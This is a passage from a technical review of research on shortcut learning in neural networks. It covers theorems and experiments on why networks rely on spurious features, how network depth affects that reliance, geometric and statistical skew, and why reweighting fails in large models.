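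When Du instead labelled the images by a digit that identified the class perfectly, the network's predictions followed the digit 99% of the time and depended little on the photograph. The same kind of complex feature can therefore be important or almost irrelevant, depending on how well the simple feature predicts the label. Du cautions that such a clear hierarchy may be hard to find outside synthetic data.

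### A theorem about XOR and a spurious bit

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove that an early lead can persist through a long stretch of training. Their inputs are d bits, each +1 or −1. The label is

y = −x₁x₂,

which is the XOR of the first two bits. The third bit, x₃, agrees with the label with probability 1 − λ, and the other d − 3 bits are random.

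The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units. Four units can compute the label exactly as ½(|x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|), and two can compute the shortcut x₃. Training uses *minibatch SGD* (stochastic gradient descent), which estimates the gradient from a batch of examples at each step. Every batch is new, so the network cannot memorize examples. Both layers train at once on the logistic loss, whereas the proofs in the previous section assume that the layers are trained one at a time.

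Each hidden unit has input weights w and an output weight a, all of which start small. Early in training, the push on w₃ is about a(½ − λ), which does not depend on the unit's other input weights. The push toward learning XOR is much weaker because, while a unit stays on, its output is linear in x₁ and x₂, and a linear function is uncorrelated with their product. Only examples in which the unit's other inputs nearly cancel push it toward XOR, because x₁ and x₂ then determine whether it switches on. Initially, a share on the order of 1/√d of examples meet this condition.

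LaBonte and Muthukumar divide training into phases, with step size η and initial weights of size θ.

- **Aligning the signs (phase Ia).** In about half the units, w₃ and a start with opposite signs. The push on w₃ always has the sign of a, so these weights shrink to zero and change sign. This takes on the order of √(log d/d)/η steps, a tiny part of training.
- **Rapid growth (phase Ib).** Once the signs match, each step increases w₃ by an amount roughly proportional to η(|w₃| + θ), so it grows exponentially. The XOR weights also grow, but from a head start that is smaller by a factor of about √d. After on the order of log log d/η steps, x₃ determines the network's answer on almost every input.
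- **Suppression (phase II).** The majority examples now have a margin of about γ and the minority examples a margin of about −γ, where γ is the size of the score that x₃ produces. As γ grows, the growth of w₃ slows down, and the growth rate of the XOR weights shrinks roughly as e^(−γ). This is gradient starvation, and the phase takes up most of training.

The theorem covers training for on the order of log d/η steps, or slightly fewer if the initial weights are larger. Glasgow had already proved that a network needs about this long to learn XOR when there is no spurious bit. By the end, with high probability, accuracy is at least 1 − d^(−C) on the majority and at most d^(−C) on the minority for some positive constant C, so the two accuracies tend to 1 and 0 as d grows.

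The proof requires λ to shrink faster than 1/log d, but only for the suppression phase, where this condition ensures that w₃ keeps growing. The earlier phases also occur when λ is constant. 1/log d (natural log) is about 0.14 for a thousand inputs and 0.07 for a million, but the theorem gives no constants from which to calculate a threshold for a particular d.

Minority examples can be numerous even as their share shrinks. For instance, the condition allows λ = 1/(log d)², and the theorem assumes batches so large that each would still contain far more than d minority examples. The network therefore fails despite seeing many counterexamples, because majority examples outnumber them in each batch average and the XOR weights are still too small for the counterexamples to help.

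LaBonte and Muthukumar also simulated a network with 100 inputs and ten hidden units, using λ = 0.1 and batches of 5,000. Although each batch contained about 500 minority examples, the spurious weights grew rapidly and then levelled off, while the XOR weights stayed small. The theorem does not cover deeper networks, non-binary data, repeated use of the same examples, several competing spurious features or longer training.

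### When the minority share stays constant

If λ is constant, the spurious weights level off where γ = ln((1 − λ)/λ), the same score as in the starvation calculation. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, the weights overshot this level and then shrank, which weakened the suppression. For large enough λ, several hidden units began to learn XOR around step 500, and the network eventually classified both groups perfectly.

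LaBonte and Muthukumar support this with an idealized calculation for a single hidden unit. Once the spurious weight has reached its ceiling, the XOR weight grows exponentially at the rate

R = 2λ(1 − λ)·ln((1 − λ)/λ).

The time it needs to overtake the spurious weight is therefore inversely proportional to R. If it starts at 0.001 and the step size is 0.05, as in the simulations, this takes about 370 steps for λ = 10%, 1,700 for 1% and 11,400 for 0.1%. The formula is useful only for strong correlations. As λ approaches one half, R falls to zero, which would imply that XOR becomes impossible to learn just as the spurious correlation disappears. This error arises because the calculation ties the unit's output weight to its spurious weight. LaBonte and Muthukumar call their evidence for constant λ preliminary, and there is still no proof for the whole network.

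### Slower learning of the core feature

Qiu and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern for a wider range of functions. They computed the core and spurious features from separate groups of bits, which let them vary the complexity of each. In one experiment, the spurious feature was the parity of four bits and the core feature the parity of ten, and the two agreed on 90% of examples. A network with one hidden layer of 100 units learned the spurious parity before the core parity. Even when the features agreed on 99% of examples, the network eventually fitted the core feature perfectly.

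Networks learned the core feature considerably more slowly when a spurious feature was present. Simpler spurious features and stronger correlations generally caused longer delays, but even a spurious feature almost as complex as the core feature slowed learning. The strength of the correlation made little difference up to a threshold, beyond which the delay increased sharply. Qiu and colleagues generated new examples throughout training in these experiments. When data was limited, slower learning also led to worse final performance.

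For parities, they estimate the spurious feature's head start from the gradients at initialization. With n input bits, a spurious parity of s bits and a core parity of c bits, the formula implies that the initial gradient is larger for the spurious weights than for the core weights by a factor on the order of n^((c−s)/2). This is n³ for a four-bit spurious parity and a ten-bit core parity. The factor is multiplied by the strength of the correlation, so a weak correlation can cancel the advantage if the two features are similar in complexity.

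Some hidden units specialized in the spurious bits and others in the core bits. When the correlation was strong, the spurious units kept large weights even after long training, but at about 60% agreement the spurious feature gradually faded. LaBonte and Muthukumar observed a similar split between units in their simulations.

The loss function helps explain why the spurious feature persists. Suppose the core feature contributes a score of size c and the spurious feature a score of size s. The margin is then c + s for majority examples and c − s for minority examples. For large c, the average loss is approximately

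e^(−c) × [(1 − λ)e^(−s) + λe^s],

which is smallest at s = ½·ln((1 − λ)/λ). For λ = 10%, the best spurious score falls from 2.20 to 1.10 as the core score grows, but no further. Qiu and colleagues state that it would fall to zero in the limit, which does not follow from their formula if the core score is fixed at any large value. A spurious score of 1.10 does no harm to accuracy once the core score is larger, but it still makes the network less confident about minority examples.

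These results seem to contradict those of Shah and colleagues, whose networks ignored the complex features completely. Part of the difference is that most of their data contained no examples that the simple feature would misclassify, so no errors remained to keep driving the networks to learn the complex ones. Their noisy linear feature did leave such errors, but the networks saw the same 40,000 examples repeatedly and could reduce the loss by memorizing the ambiguous ones. Qiu and colleagues' networks could not do this because they saw new examples at every step. This explanation is plausible, but neither paper isolates the effect of memorization.

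### Separating the groups early in training

If a network learns the spurious feature first, its early outputs should differ between majority and minority examples. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, prove this for wide networks with one hidden layer, trained with squared loss on inputs that are each the sum of a core vector, a spurious vector and noise. The proof relies on an earlier result that such networks behave almost like linear models early in training.

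During this period, each feature's contribution to the output grows in proportion to its squared length times its correlation with the label. If 5% of the examples are in the minority, the correlation is 0.90 for the spurious feature and 1 for the core feature. A spurious vector as long as the core vector then grows 90% as fast, and one twice as long grows 3.6 times as fast. The spurious feature pushes the outputs for majority examples towards their labels and the outputs for minority examples away from theirs. If the majority is large enough and the noise small enough, the outputs separate nearly all the examples into the right groups.

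Yang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the core feature's contribution to the output for majority examples at a later point, still early in training. The bound is about √2 × R_spurious / R_core, where R is the amount of noise in a feature relative to the feature's length. If R is ten times smaller for the spurious feature than for the core feature, the core feature contributes at most about 0.14 to an output whose target is +1 or −1. Like the XOR theorem, this result requires the minority's share to shrink, in this case as the number of training examples grows.

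In this model, a feature is simple if it has little noise relative to its length. The theorem shows that a strong spurious feature with little noise can dominate a weaker core feature even though both are linear. In an experiment with coloured digits, where colour was the spurious feature, a small convolutional network's output depended almost entirely on colour until the second pass through the training data. Yang and colleagues report similar results on Waterbirds.

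The separation can fail when the two features develop together. Qiu and colleagues showed this with staircase functions, in which each term helps the network learn the next. When the spurious feature was a seven-bit staircase and the core feature a 14-bit one, the network learned parts of both at the same time. Qiu and colleagues then tested two methods that identify minority examples early in training, including the one by Yang and colleagues. Both worked well when the features were parities of very different complexity. On the staircases, and on a harder set of joined images, the overlap between the identified group and the true minority stayed below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

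## Whether deeper networks rely more on shortcuts

The theorems about how training handles a spurious feature cover networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) extends the theory to more general data sets, but still with one hidden layer. These results don't show whether adding layers makes a network rely more on shortcuts, and there are plausible arguments for both answers.

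### Two opposed arguments

According to the *composition argument*, depth reduces reliance on shortcuts. It has four premises:

- The core rule is a composition of small functions, which a shallow network can compute only with many units.
- The shortcut has no such structure, so extra layers do not make it cheaper.
- Gradient descent can find the compact deep version of the core rule.
- A network is more likely to learn a rule that it can represent cheaply.

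Parameter counts support the first premise for some functions but are not evidence for or against the last two. The argument would fail if networks deep enough to learn a compositional core rule still relied on the shortcut as much as shallower networks did.

According to the *availability argument*, depth increases reliance on shortcuts. It has three premises:

- The shortcut is easier to extract from the input than the core feature.
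- Networks rely on easily extracted features more than their predictivity warrants.
- Extra layers strengthen this tendency.

This argument would fail if the excess reliance stayed the same or fell as researchers added layers and kept the data fixed.

Both mechanisms could operate in the same network, in which case the effect of depth would depend on the task. If the core rule is a simple function of the input, only the availability argument applies.

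### Setting predictivity and availability separately

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) tested the availability argument on artificial data. Each example starts as two numbers, a core feature z_c and a shortcut feature z_s. Within each class, each feature follows a normal distribution with variance 1, and its mean is +μ for one class and −μ for the other. The best way to guess the class from one feature is by its sign, so a predictivity of 0.90 requires μ = 1.28, and 0.85 requires μ = 1.04. The two features have a correlation of 0.6 within each class.

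The network receives a list of 100 numbers,

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c,

where w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1. The amplifications α_s and α_c control availability. Amplifying a feature adds no information about the label, because a classifier that knew the two directions could recover both features exactly at any amplification.

Some use of the shortcut is justified, so Hermann and colleagues compare each network with the *Bayes-optimal classifier*, the most accurate possible rule for the training distribution. For predictivities of 0.90 and 0.85, the log-odds of the label are

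2.06 z_c + 0.84 z_s.

The corresponding rule is right on 90.7% of examples, barely more than the 90% for the core feature alone.

To measure reliance, they test each classifier on a grid of 900 combinations of the two features. A classifier scores +1 if it follows only the shortcut, −1 if it follows only the core feature, and 0 if it follows both equally. The *shortcut bias* is the network's score minus the optimal classifier's, which is about −0.67 for the rule above. A network with a bias between 0 and about 0.67 therefore relies on the shortcut more than the optimal classifier does, but still relies mainly on the core feature.

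### What happened when they added layers

The standard network in these experiments had eight layers of 128 ReLU units and was trained on 3,200 examples. When both features had a predictivity of 0.90, networks favoured the more amplified one. With enough amplification, they favoured the shortcut even when it was less predictive.

Hermann and colleagues then varied depth and width with the data settings fixed. They amplified the shortcut 64 times as much as the core feature and set its predictivity to 0.85, compared with 0.90 for the core feature. The bias toward the shortcut increased with depth.

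They also compared types of unit in networks of depth 2 and width 128, using equally predictive features and an amplification ratio of 32. Networks with ReLU or tanh units were more biased than networks with linear units, which output the weighted sum of their inputs unchanged. Even a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units produced a bias.

The result for linear networks makes sense because rescaling a feature does not change the best linear fit. If the shortcut is 64 times larger, a weight 64 times smaller gives the same output. But a linear model learns a larger feature faster, so it would also rely too much on the shortcut if training ended early. The standard training run lasted a fixed 100 passes through the data, so some of the depth effect could come from deeper networks needing longer to learn the weaker feature.

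This is direct evidence for the availability argument, but the best rule in these experiments is linear. Extra layers could not make the core rule easier to represent, so the experiments could not test the composition argument. In another experiment, Hermann and colleagues made the core feature harder to recover by passing it through several random tanh layers before adding it to the input. Networks then favoured the shortcut, which had not gone through these layers, even though both features had the same amplification. That task comes closer to requiring composition, but the experiment varied the number of random layers, not the depth of the trained network.

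### A theorem about the direction of the bias

Hermann and colleagues also use the neural tangent kernel to analyse very wide networks with one hidden layer. An *eigenfunction* of this kernel is a pattern of outputs that the kernel only rescales, and its *eigenvalue* determines how fast the network learns that pattern. The researchers write the network's predictions in terms of these eigenfunctions, change the amplification of one feature, and measure how well the new predictions align with the old ones. An alignment of 1 means that they are the same up to a constant factor. The more the alignment changes when a feature's amplification changes, the more the network relies on that feature.

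In a linear network, the alignment always stays at 1, so the analysis finds no bias towards either feature. In a ReLU network, the first difference between the two features appears in the ninth derivative of the alignment, where it equals

5670 (pq)⁸(p² − q²) / (p² + q²)⁹,

with p = α_s μ_s for the shortcut and q = α_c μ_c for the core feature. The network is therefore more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of amplification and μ. For predictivities of 0.85 and 0.90, that is the shortcut once its amplification is more than 1.24 times the core feature's.

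This gives a simple rule for how availability trades off against predictivity, but the predicted effect is tiny. Under the same approximations, doubling the amplification of one of two equally strong features changes the alignment by about two parts in ten million. The ninth-derivative difference also shrinks when the features are very unequal, to about 10⁻¹⁰ at the amplification ratio of 64 used in the depth experiment. The theorem predicts the direction of the bias but cannot explain the large biases in the experiments.

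The proof also assumes that examples of each class lie very close together, and it uses a quadratic approximation of the ReLU kernel. Hermann and colleagues call the bias "an inevitable consequence of nonlinear architectures", which is a stronger claim than their theorem supports. The theorem doesn't cover the effect of adding layers, so their evidence on depth is only experimental.

### Shortcuts that dominate linear networks

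Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, seem to contradict the result for linear networks. They study data that form clusters, where the clusters that contain the spurious feature hold most of the examples. In a linear network, the directions that point to large clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them faster. These directions also keep more influence after training. If the cluster centres are at right angles to each other and at distance 1 from the origin, the final weight on the direction of a cluster has size

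π / (π + V),

where π is the cluster's share of the examples and V is the average variance within clusters. The table applies this to two majority clusters with 47.5% of the examples each and two minority clusters with 2.5% each.

| Variance within clusters | Weight for a majority cluster | Weight for a minority cluster | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 1.4 |
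| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 10.2 |

The two papers define the problem differently. Lim and colleagues measure how much the shortcut contributes to the output, whereas Hermann and colleagues measure how far a network's reliance on it exceeds that of an optimal classifier. The weights in the table belong to the linear function with the lowest squared loss on the training distribution, so a network with these weights has no excess reliance compared with the best linear rule, however much the shortcut contributes. Lim and colleagues also change the proportions of the groups, while Hermann and colleagues change the amplification of a feature.

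The theorems of Hermann and colleagues require tight clusters, however, and Lim and colleagues object that real clusters are not tight. This matters because, as the first row of the table shows, the group proportions have no effect on the final weights when the clusters have no spread. Similarly, in a small experiment with a two-layer ReLU network, the decision boundary tilted towards the larger clusters only when the clusters were spread out. A penalty on large outputs, which some methods use to reduce reliance on shortcuts, does not remove this effect in the linear case.

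Lim and colleagues also measure availability on real photographs, as the alignment between a set of labels and the kernel's leading eigenfunctions. In a ResNet-18 pretrained on other images, the "shortcut labels" for Waterbirds had higher availability than the true labels. However, Lim and colleagues chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so the result partly confirms that the kernel reflects what the network learned, and is weaker evidence that availability determined the outcome.

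### Photographs

Hermann and colleagues looked for excess reliance in photographs by training ResNet-18 on versions of Waterbirds. They fixed the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on images where bird and background matched and fell sharply on images where they conflicted. An optimal classifier's accuracy would have changed much less. They found the same pattern on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with "attractive" as the label to predict and smiling as the other feature.

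These comparisons probably overstate the bias if the optimal classifier can identify the bird's type without error. A network trained on 1,200 images cannot, so giving the background more weight is reasonable. The experiments that changed the background's availability are more convincing. Networks relied more on the bird when Hermann and colleagues enlarged it, removed parts of the background or turned the background grey. In artificial images of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, ResNet-18 relied more on the larger shape even when it was less predictive.

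None of these tests varied depth. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) did so in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*. They used ordinary training on Waterbirds, two CelebA tasks and MultiNLI, a language task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They compared ResNets with 18 to 152 layers and varied the depth of VGG, another image architecture, and BERT, a language model. Some networks started from random weights, and others had already been trained on a large general data set (*pre-trained*).

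| Starting point | Task | Effect of greater depth on worst-group error |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | All four tasks | Negligible |
| Pre-trained | Waterbirds and MultiNLI | Lower error |
| Pre-trained | Two CelebA tasks | Negligible |

On Waterbirds, the pre-trained ResNet with 152 layers had about 18% lower worst-group error than the one with 18 layers, which is the opposite of what the availability argument predicts. But deeper networks also have more parameters, and Pham and colleagues found similar improvements when they made pre-trained networks wider, so the benefit may not come from depth itself. A larger pre-trained network may start with better features for recognizing birds.

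Worst-group error is also a coarser measure than shortcut bias. It falls when a network relies less on the background, but also when the network gets better at recognizing birds while giving the background the same weight. The negligible effect of depth in networks trained from random weights could therefore be the sum of two opposite effects that cancel out. The result does rule out a large increase in worst-group error with depth on these tasks, at least for the architectures that Pham and colleagues tested.

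### Fewer directions in deeper networks

Depth might strengthen a bias because deeper networks tend to represent inputs along fewer independent directions. Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2021), in *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, measured this with the *effective rank*, which is high when many directions carry similar amounts of variation and low when a few dominate. They computed it from how similar the inputs' representations were in the last hidden layer.

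Linear layers show how depth can lower the effective rank. If each layer keeps one direction at full strength and halves another, the second direction has about a thousandth of the first's strength after ten layers. The directions in real layers do not align this neatly, but the rank of a product of matrices still cannot exceed the lowest rank among them.

Huh and colleagues drew 4,096 sets of random weights for networks with up to 16 layers. Deeper networks usually had a lower effective rank, whether their units were linear or ReLU. The pattern persisted after training to zero error and also appeared with other optimizers, including random search. Deep networks struggled to fit linear functions whose outputs depended on many independent directions, although shallow ones fitted them perfectly. Huh and colleagues tried many training settings but could not rule out that a better optimizer would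 succeed.

This could support the availability argument if a low-rank network kept the direction of the shortcut and dropped that of the core feature, but low rank alone does not determine which one the network keeps. Huh and colleagues found that low-rank solutions often generalized well, and in one experiment networks with four or eight layers did better than shallower and deeper ones. They also stress that their claim is about the representation, not the simplicity of the function. Depth isn't necessary for the low-rank bias, since *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) reports low-rank weights in networks with a single hidden layer.

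### What different layers contribute

Another approach is to locate the shortcut within a network. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, divided image networks into six blocks of layers. They trained some blocks on clean data, where the spurious feature was uninformative, and others on skewed data, where it nearly always matched the label. They then measured each network's error on clean test images and calculated two quantities:

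- *Encoding* measures how much the early blocks lead later ones to use the shortcut. It is the amount by which the error falls if the early blocks learn from clean data while the later ones still learn from skewed data.
- *Forgetting* measures how much the early blocks deprive later ones of the core feature. It is the extra error that remains if the early blocks learn from skewed data and the later ones from clean data.

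Adding blocks one at a time shows how much each contributes to the increase in error that the skewed data caused. The table gives each block's share of the total increase for a pre-trained ResNet-18, whose last block is a single linear layer.

| Spurious feature | Measure | Blocks 1–4 | Block 5 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark on small photographs | Encoding | 85% | 16% | 0% |
| | Forgetting | 5% | 19% | 76% |
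| Background in Waterbirds | Encoding | 65% | 35% | 0% |
| | Forgetting | 5% | 29% | 67% |
| Gender in a hair-colour task | Encoding | 30% | 65% | 6% |
| | Forgetting | 4% | 16% | 80% |

Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shallow layers mostly encode spurious features and deeper layers mostly forget core ones. The table supports that order, but "shallow" describes the watermark much better than gender, which the network encodes mostly in the fifth of six blocks. No single block accounted for the whole shortcut in any of the networks.

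"Forgetting" is also a misleading name for what happens in the last layer. In the Waterbirds row, 67% of the extra error disappears when only this layer is trained on clean images. The layers below it, though trained on skewed images, must therefore still represent much of the information about the bird, which the last layer fails to use when it too is trained on skewed images. Qiu and colleagues similarly found that a network can represent a core feature without relying on it.

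These experiments compare layers within a network, not networks of different depths. A late layer may make little use of the core feature because the layer is near the output, and a shallower network also has layers near its output. The results therefore can't show whether adding layers would increase total error.

### A core rule that needs composition

The closest existing test of the composition argument comes from grammar. To turn "The cat has slept" into a question, a model could move either the main auxiliary verb or the first auxiliary verb to the front. Both rules give "Has the cat slept?" They differ for "The cat that can swim has slept", where moving the first auxiliary gives "Can the cat that swim has slept?" The correct rule, moving the main auxiliary, depends on how phrases nest, so it is a natural candidate for a compositional core rule, with the rule based on word order as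 the shortcut.

In *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, Mueller and Linzen (2023) trained versions of the pre-trained language model T5 on 100,000 examples that fit both rules, then tested them on sentences where the rules differ. They did the same for turning active sentences into passive ones. Adding layers raised accuracy much more than adding a similar number of parameters by widening the model. After rescaling the parameter counts to the same range as accuracy, they found a slope of 0.70 for the number of layers, 0.25 for the width of the feed-forward layers and 0.13 for the size of the word representations. On the active-to-passive task, a narrow model with 12 layers in each half did significantly better than a wide model with four, even though the wide model had more parameters.

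This favours the composition argument, but the effect may depend on pre-training. The models had already been trained on about 34 billion words of web text, which would have included many sentences where the word-order rule fails. Depth may have helped them learn grammar from that text, making the correct rule more available before they were trained on the ambiguous examples. To exclude this possibility, *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) tests transformers, the type of network behind T5, without pre-training. Petty and Frank (2021), in *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, had found that such transformers followed word order across a wide range of grammatical tasks, even more strongly than comparable recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. An architecture capable of composition is evidently not enough for a network to learn the compositional rule.

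### The missing experiment

The evidence favours the availability argument for tasks whose core rule is a simple function of the input, though this evidence comes mainly from small fully connected networks. It favours the composition argument for grammar after pre-training. Neither argument predicts the results on photographs well, because depth made little difference in networks trained from random weights and sometimes helped pre-trained ones.

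None of these studies varies depth while controlling how well each feature predicts the label, using networks without pre-training and a task with a compositional core rule and an easy shortcut. The random hierarchy model, in which nested rules link each string of symbols to its class, would suit such an experiment. Researchers could add one symbol to each string that indicates the correct class 95% of the time. The rest of the string determines the class exactly, so the optimal classifier would ignore the added symbol, and any reliance on it would be more than the task requires.

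Each network would also have to learn the task without the extra symbol. Otherwise, a shallow network might rely on the shortcut only because it cannot learn the core rule from the available examples. Among networks that can learn it, reliance on the shortcut should fall with depth if the composition argument is right, at least until further layers stop making the core rule easier to represent. If the availability argument is right, reliance should rise with depth. If both mechanisms operate, it could fall at first and then rise. The networks would need similar numbers of parameters to separate the effect of depth from that of size. They would also need enough training that slow learning of the core rule is not mistaken for a lasting preference for the shortcut.

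## Why a few counterexamples do not correct the model

The ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds fitted all 56 training images of waterbirds on land, which contradict the background rule, but still misclassified 40% of the test images in its worst group. Its fit to these counterexamples did not carry over to new ones.

A model might rely on a spurious feature because the core feature is unreliable or slow to learn. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied tasks that rule out both explanations. In these tasks, a linear rule based on the core feature is always right. The spurious feature takes only two values, agrees with the label in most training examples, and is independent of the core feature given the label. Even so, they found two mechanisms that make a linear classifier rely on the spurious feature.

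### Geometric skew

The first mechanism concerns the *maximum-margin classifier*, which has the smallest *norm* (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) of all linear classifiers that give every training example a margin of at least 1. When a linear rule can separate the classes, gradient descent on the logistic loss slowly approaches the direction of this classifier.

In the simplest case, the maximum-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature. Suppose the core feature equals the label and has weight w_c, and the spurious feature is +1 or −1 and has weight w_s. The margin is then w_c + w_s for majority examples and w_c − w_s for minority examples. Any weight on the spurious feature lowers one of these margins, so the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1 are w_c = 1 and w_s = 0. This holds even if only one example in a thousand belongs to the minority.

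But real core features vary in strength. Nagarajan and colleagues trained maximum-margin classifiers to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, and found that the norm of the weights grew with the number of training examples. They suspect, but do not prove, that larger samples contain more of the rare, difficult examples. A small minority group has fewer of these, so fitting it with the core feature takes a smaller norm than fitting the whole training set. Nagarajan and colleagues call this gap a *geometric skew*.

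A small example shows the effect. Define an example's core strength as its core feature times its label, and suppose that strengths in both groups range from 0.2 upwards. The large majority group includes examples with a strength of 0.2, but the few minority examples in the training set all happen to have a strength of at least 1. The maximum-margin classifier has to satisfy

0.2·w_c + w_s ≥ 1 and w_c − w_s ≥ 1.

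| Classifier | w_c | w_s | Norm | Smallest majority margin | Smallest minority margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | 5.00 | 0 | 5.00 | 1 | 5 |
| Maximum margin | 1.67 | 0.67 | 1.80 | 1 | 1 |

The core-only classifier needs a large weight to give the weakest majority examples a margin of 1. The maximum-margin classifier also uses the spurious feature, so it needs a smaller core weight. The minority training examples are strong enough to reach a margin of 1 even though the spurious feature counts against them. But the classifier misclassifies any new minority example with a strength below 0.4. For example, one with a strength of 0.2 gets a margin of 0.33 − 0.67 = −0.33.

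Let W_all be the smallest norm that fits all the training examples using only the core feature, and W_min the smallest norm that fits the minority. Leaving out small correction terms, the theorem by Nagarajan and colleagues states that

1 − 2√(W_min/W_all) ≤ w_s ≤ W_all/W_min − 1.

In the example, W_min/W_all is 1/5, so the bounds are about 0.1 and 4, while the true value is 0.67. The bounds are loose, but they show how reliance depends on the skew. As the minority shrinks, W_min/W_all approaches 0 and the lower bound approaches 1. Reversing the spurious feature then lowers a margin by about 2, enough to turn a margin of 1 into −1. If the two groups are equally hard to fit, the upper bound is 0.

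In the digit experiment, accuracy on test data with the correlation reversed fell steadily as the majority's share of the training data rose. The theorem covers only linear classifiers, but Nagarajan and colleagues use the same geometric argument to interpret failures in deep networks. In one case, they tinted most photographs of cats and dogs blue and the rest green, with no correlation between tint and label. A ResNet still lost at least 20 percentage points of accuracy when all the test images were green. They attribute this drop to a less visible correlation between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels.

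### Statistical skew

The second mechanism operates even when the maximum-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature, because training always stops after a finite time. Take the simplest case again, with a core feature equal to the label and a spurious feature of +1 or −1. Let p be the majority's share of the examples and t the training time. With the exponential loss e^(−margin), which behaves like the logistic loss at large margins, very small gradient steps from zero weights give

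w_c + w_s = ln(1 + 2pt) and w_c − w_s = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

The two expressions are the majority and minority margins. Both grow without limit, but the majority margin stays larger. The spurious weight therefore rises towards ½·ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.47 for a 95% majority, and stays there. Its influence fades only because the core weight keeps growing, and that growth is logarithmic.

| Training time t | w_s/w_c with a 60% majority | w_s/w_c with a 95% majority |
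|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Nagarajan and colleagues call this a *statistical skew*. Early in training, all examples have similar losses, so the average gradient pushes the spurious weight up in proportion to 2p − 1. Later gradients could correct this, but they shrink as the margins grow, much as they do in gradient starvation. For any of their tasks without a geometric skew, they prove that the ratio of the spurious contribution to the core contribution lies, up to constant factors, between

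ln[(1 + p)/(1 + √(p(1 − p)))] / ln t and ln[p/(1 − p)] / ln t.

Both bounds are zero when the groups are equally large.

In the simplest case, the statistical skew alone does not cause errors, because the weight on the core feature, w_c, always exceeds the weight on the spurious feature, w_s. When w_s/w_c is 0.18, the model would misclassify minority examples only if the spurious feature became more than five times as strong, or the core feature weakened by the same factor.

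To test whether this skew affects neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of every training image, one with a spurious feature that matched the label and one with a feature that contradicted it. They then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the contradicting ones ten to one. Duplicates do not change which classifier has the maximum margin, so any extra reliance on the spurious feature must come from the statistical skew. Both a fully connected network trained on digits and a ResNet trained on photographs relied more on the spurious feature after the duplication.

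### Larger models undo the benefit of reweighting

An obvious remedy is to give minority examples more weight in the loss. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, tested how well this works as models grow. They reweighted the loss so that every group contributed equally, then varied model size in three tasks:

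- On CelebA, a ResNet with ten layers predicted whether a celebrity was blond, with gender as the spurious feature. They varied the width from 1 to 96.
- On Waterbirds, a linear classifier used between 1 and 10,000 random ReLU features, computed from the output of a fixed, pre-trained network.
- In a simulation, the same kind of classifier learned from 3,000 artificial examples, 10% of them in the minority.

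| Worst-group test error | Best small model, reweighted | Models that fit all training examples, reweighted | Ordinary training, any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | Over 60% | Over 50% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best | About 44% |
| Simulation | 28.5% | About 55% | Over 48% |

Average test error fell as model size increased in all three tasks. The best small models could not fit every training example, and their worst-group training error was 12.4% on CelebA and 17.7% on Waterbirds.

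The last column shows that ordinary training gave poor results at every model size, though people often cite this paper as evidence that larger models rely more on spurious features. The larger models lost the benefit of reweighting. A small model cannot memorize the minority examples, so giving them a large weight forces it to learn a rule that works for them. A large model can memorize them, so it can reach zero training error without such a rule.

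Giving counterexamples more weight stops mattering once the model can make every margin large enough. In Waterbirds, reweighting gives each waterbird on land about 62 times the weight of a landbird on land. Multiplying the loss e^(−m) by 62 has the same effect as reducing the margin m by ln 62, or about 4.1. If the model can raise every margin far beyond 4.1, this fixed shift no longer affects the direction of its parameters, so the ordinary and reweighted losses lead to the same maximum-margin classifier.

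Strong penalties on large weights can restore some of the benefit of reweighting, because they stop the model from reaching zero training error. They lowered the worst-group error of large reweighted models in all three tasks, though average error rose somewhat, but they did not help ordinary training.

### The preference for memorizing fewer examples

Sagawa and colleagues argue that a large model, which can memorize the examples its rule gets wrong, tends towards the solution that requires the least memorization. In their simulation, the core feature consists of 100 noisy inputs whose average has the right sign for about 84% of examples. The spurious feature is much less noisy, so it gets almost all majority examples right and almost all minority examples wrong. A model that relies on the spurious feature has to memorize about 300 of the 3,000 examples, while one that relies on the core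 feature has to memorize about 480.

To explain why memorization is costly, Sagawa and colleagues analyse a linear classifier with one core input, one spurious input and a very large number of noise inputs. With enough noise inputs, the noise in any example is almost at right angles to the noise in every other. The classifier can then memorize an example by adding weight along that example's noise, which barely affects its other predictions. Each memorized example adds a similar amount to the squared norm. If n is the number of examples, n_min the size of the minority, σ² the total variance of the noise, and a, b and c positive constants, then:

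- some classifier that uses the spurious feature but not the core feature has a squared norm of at most a + b·n_min/σ²;
- every classifier that uses the core feature but not the spurious feature has a squared norm of at least c·n/σ².

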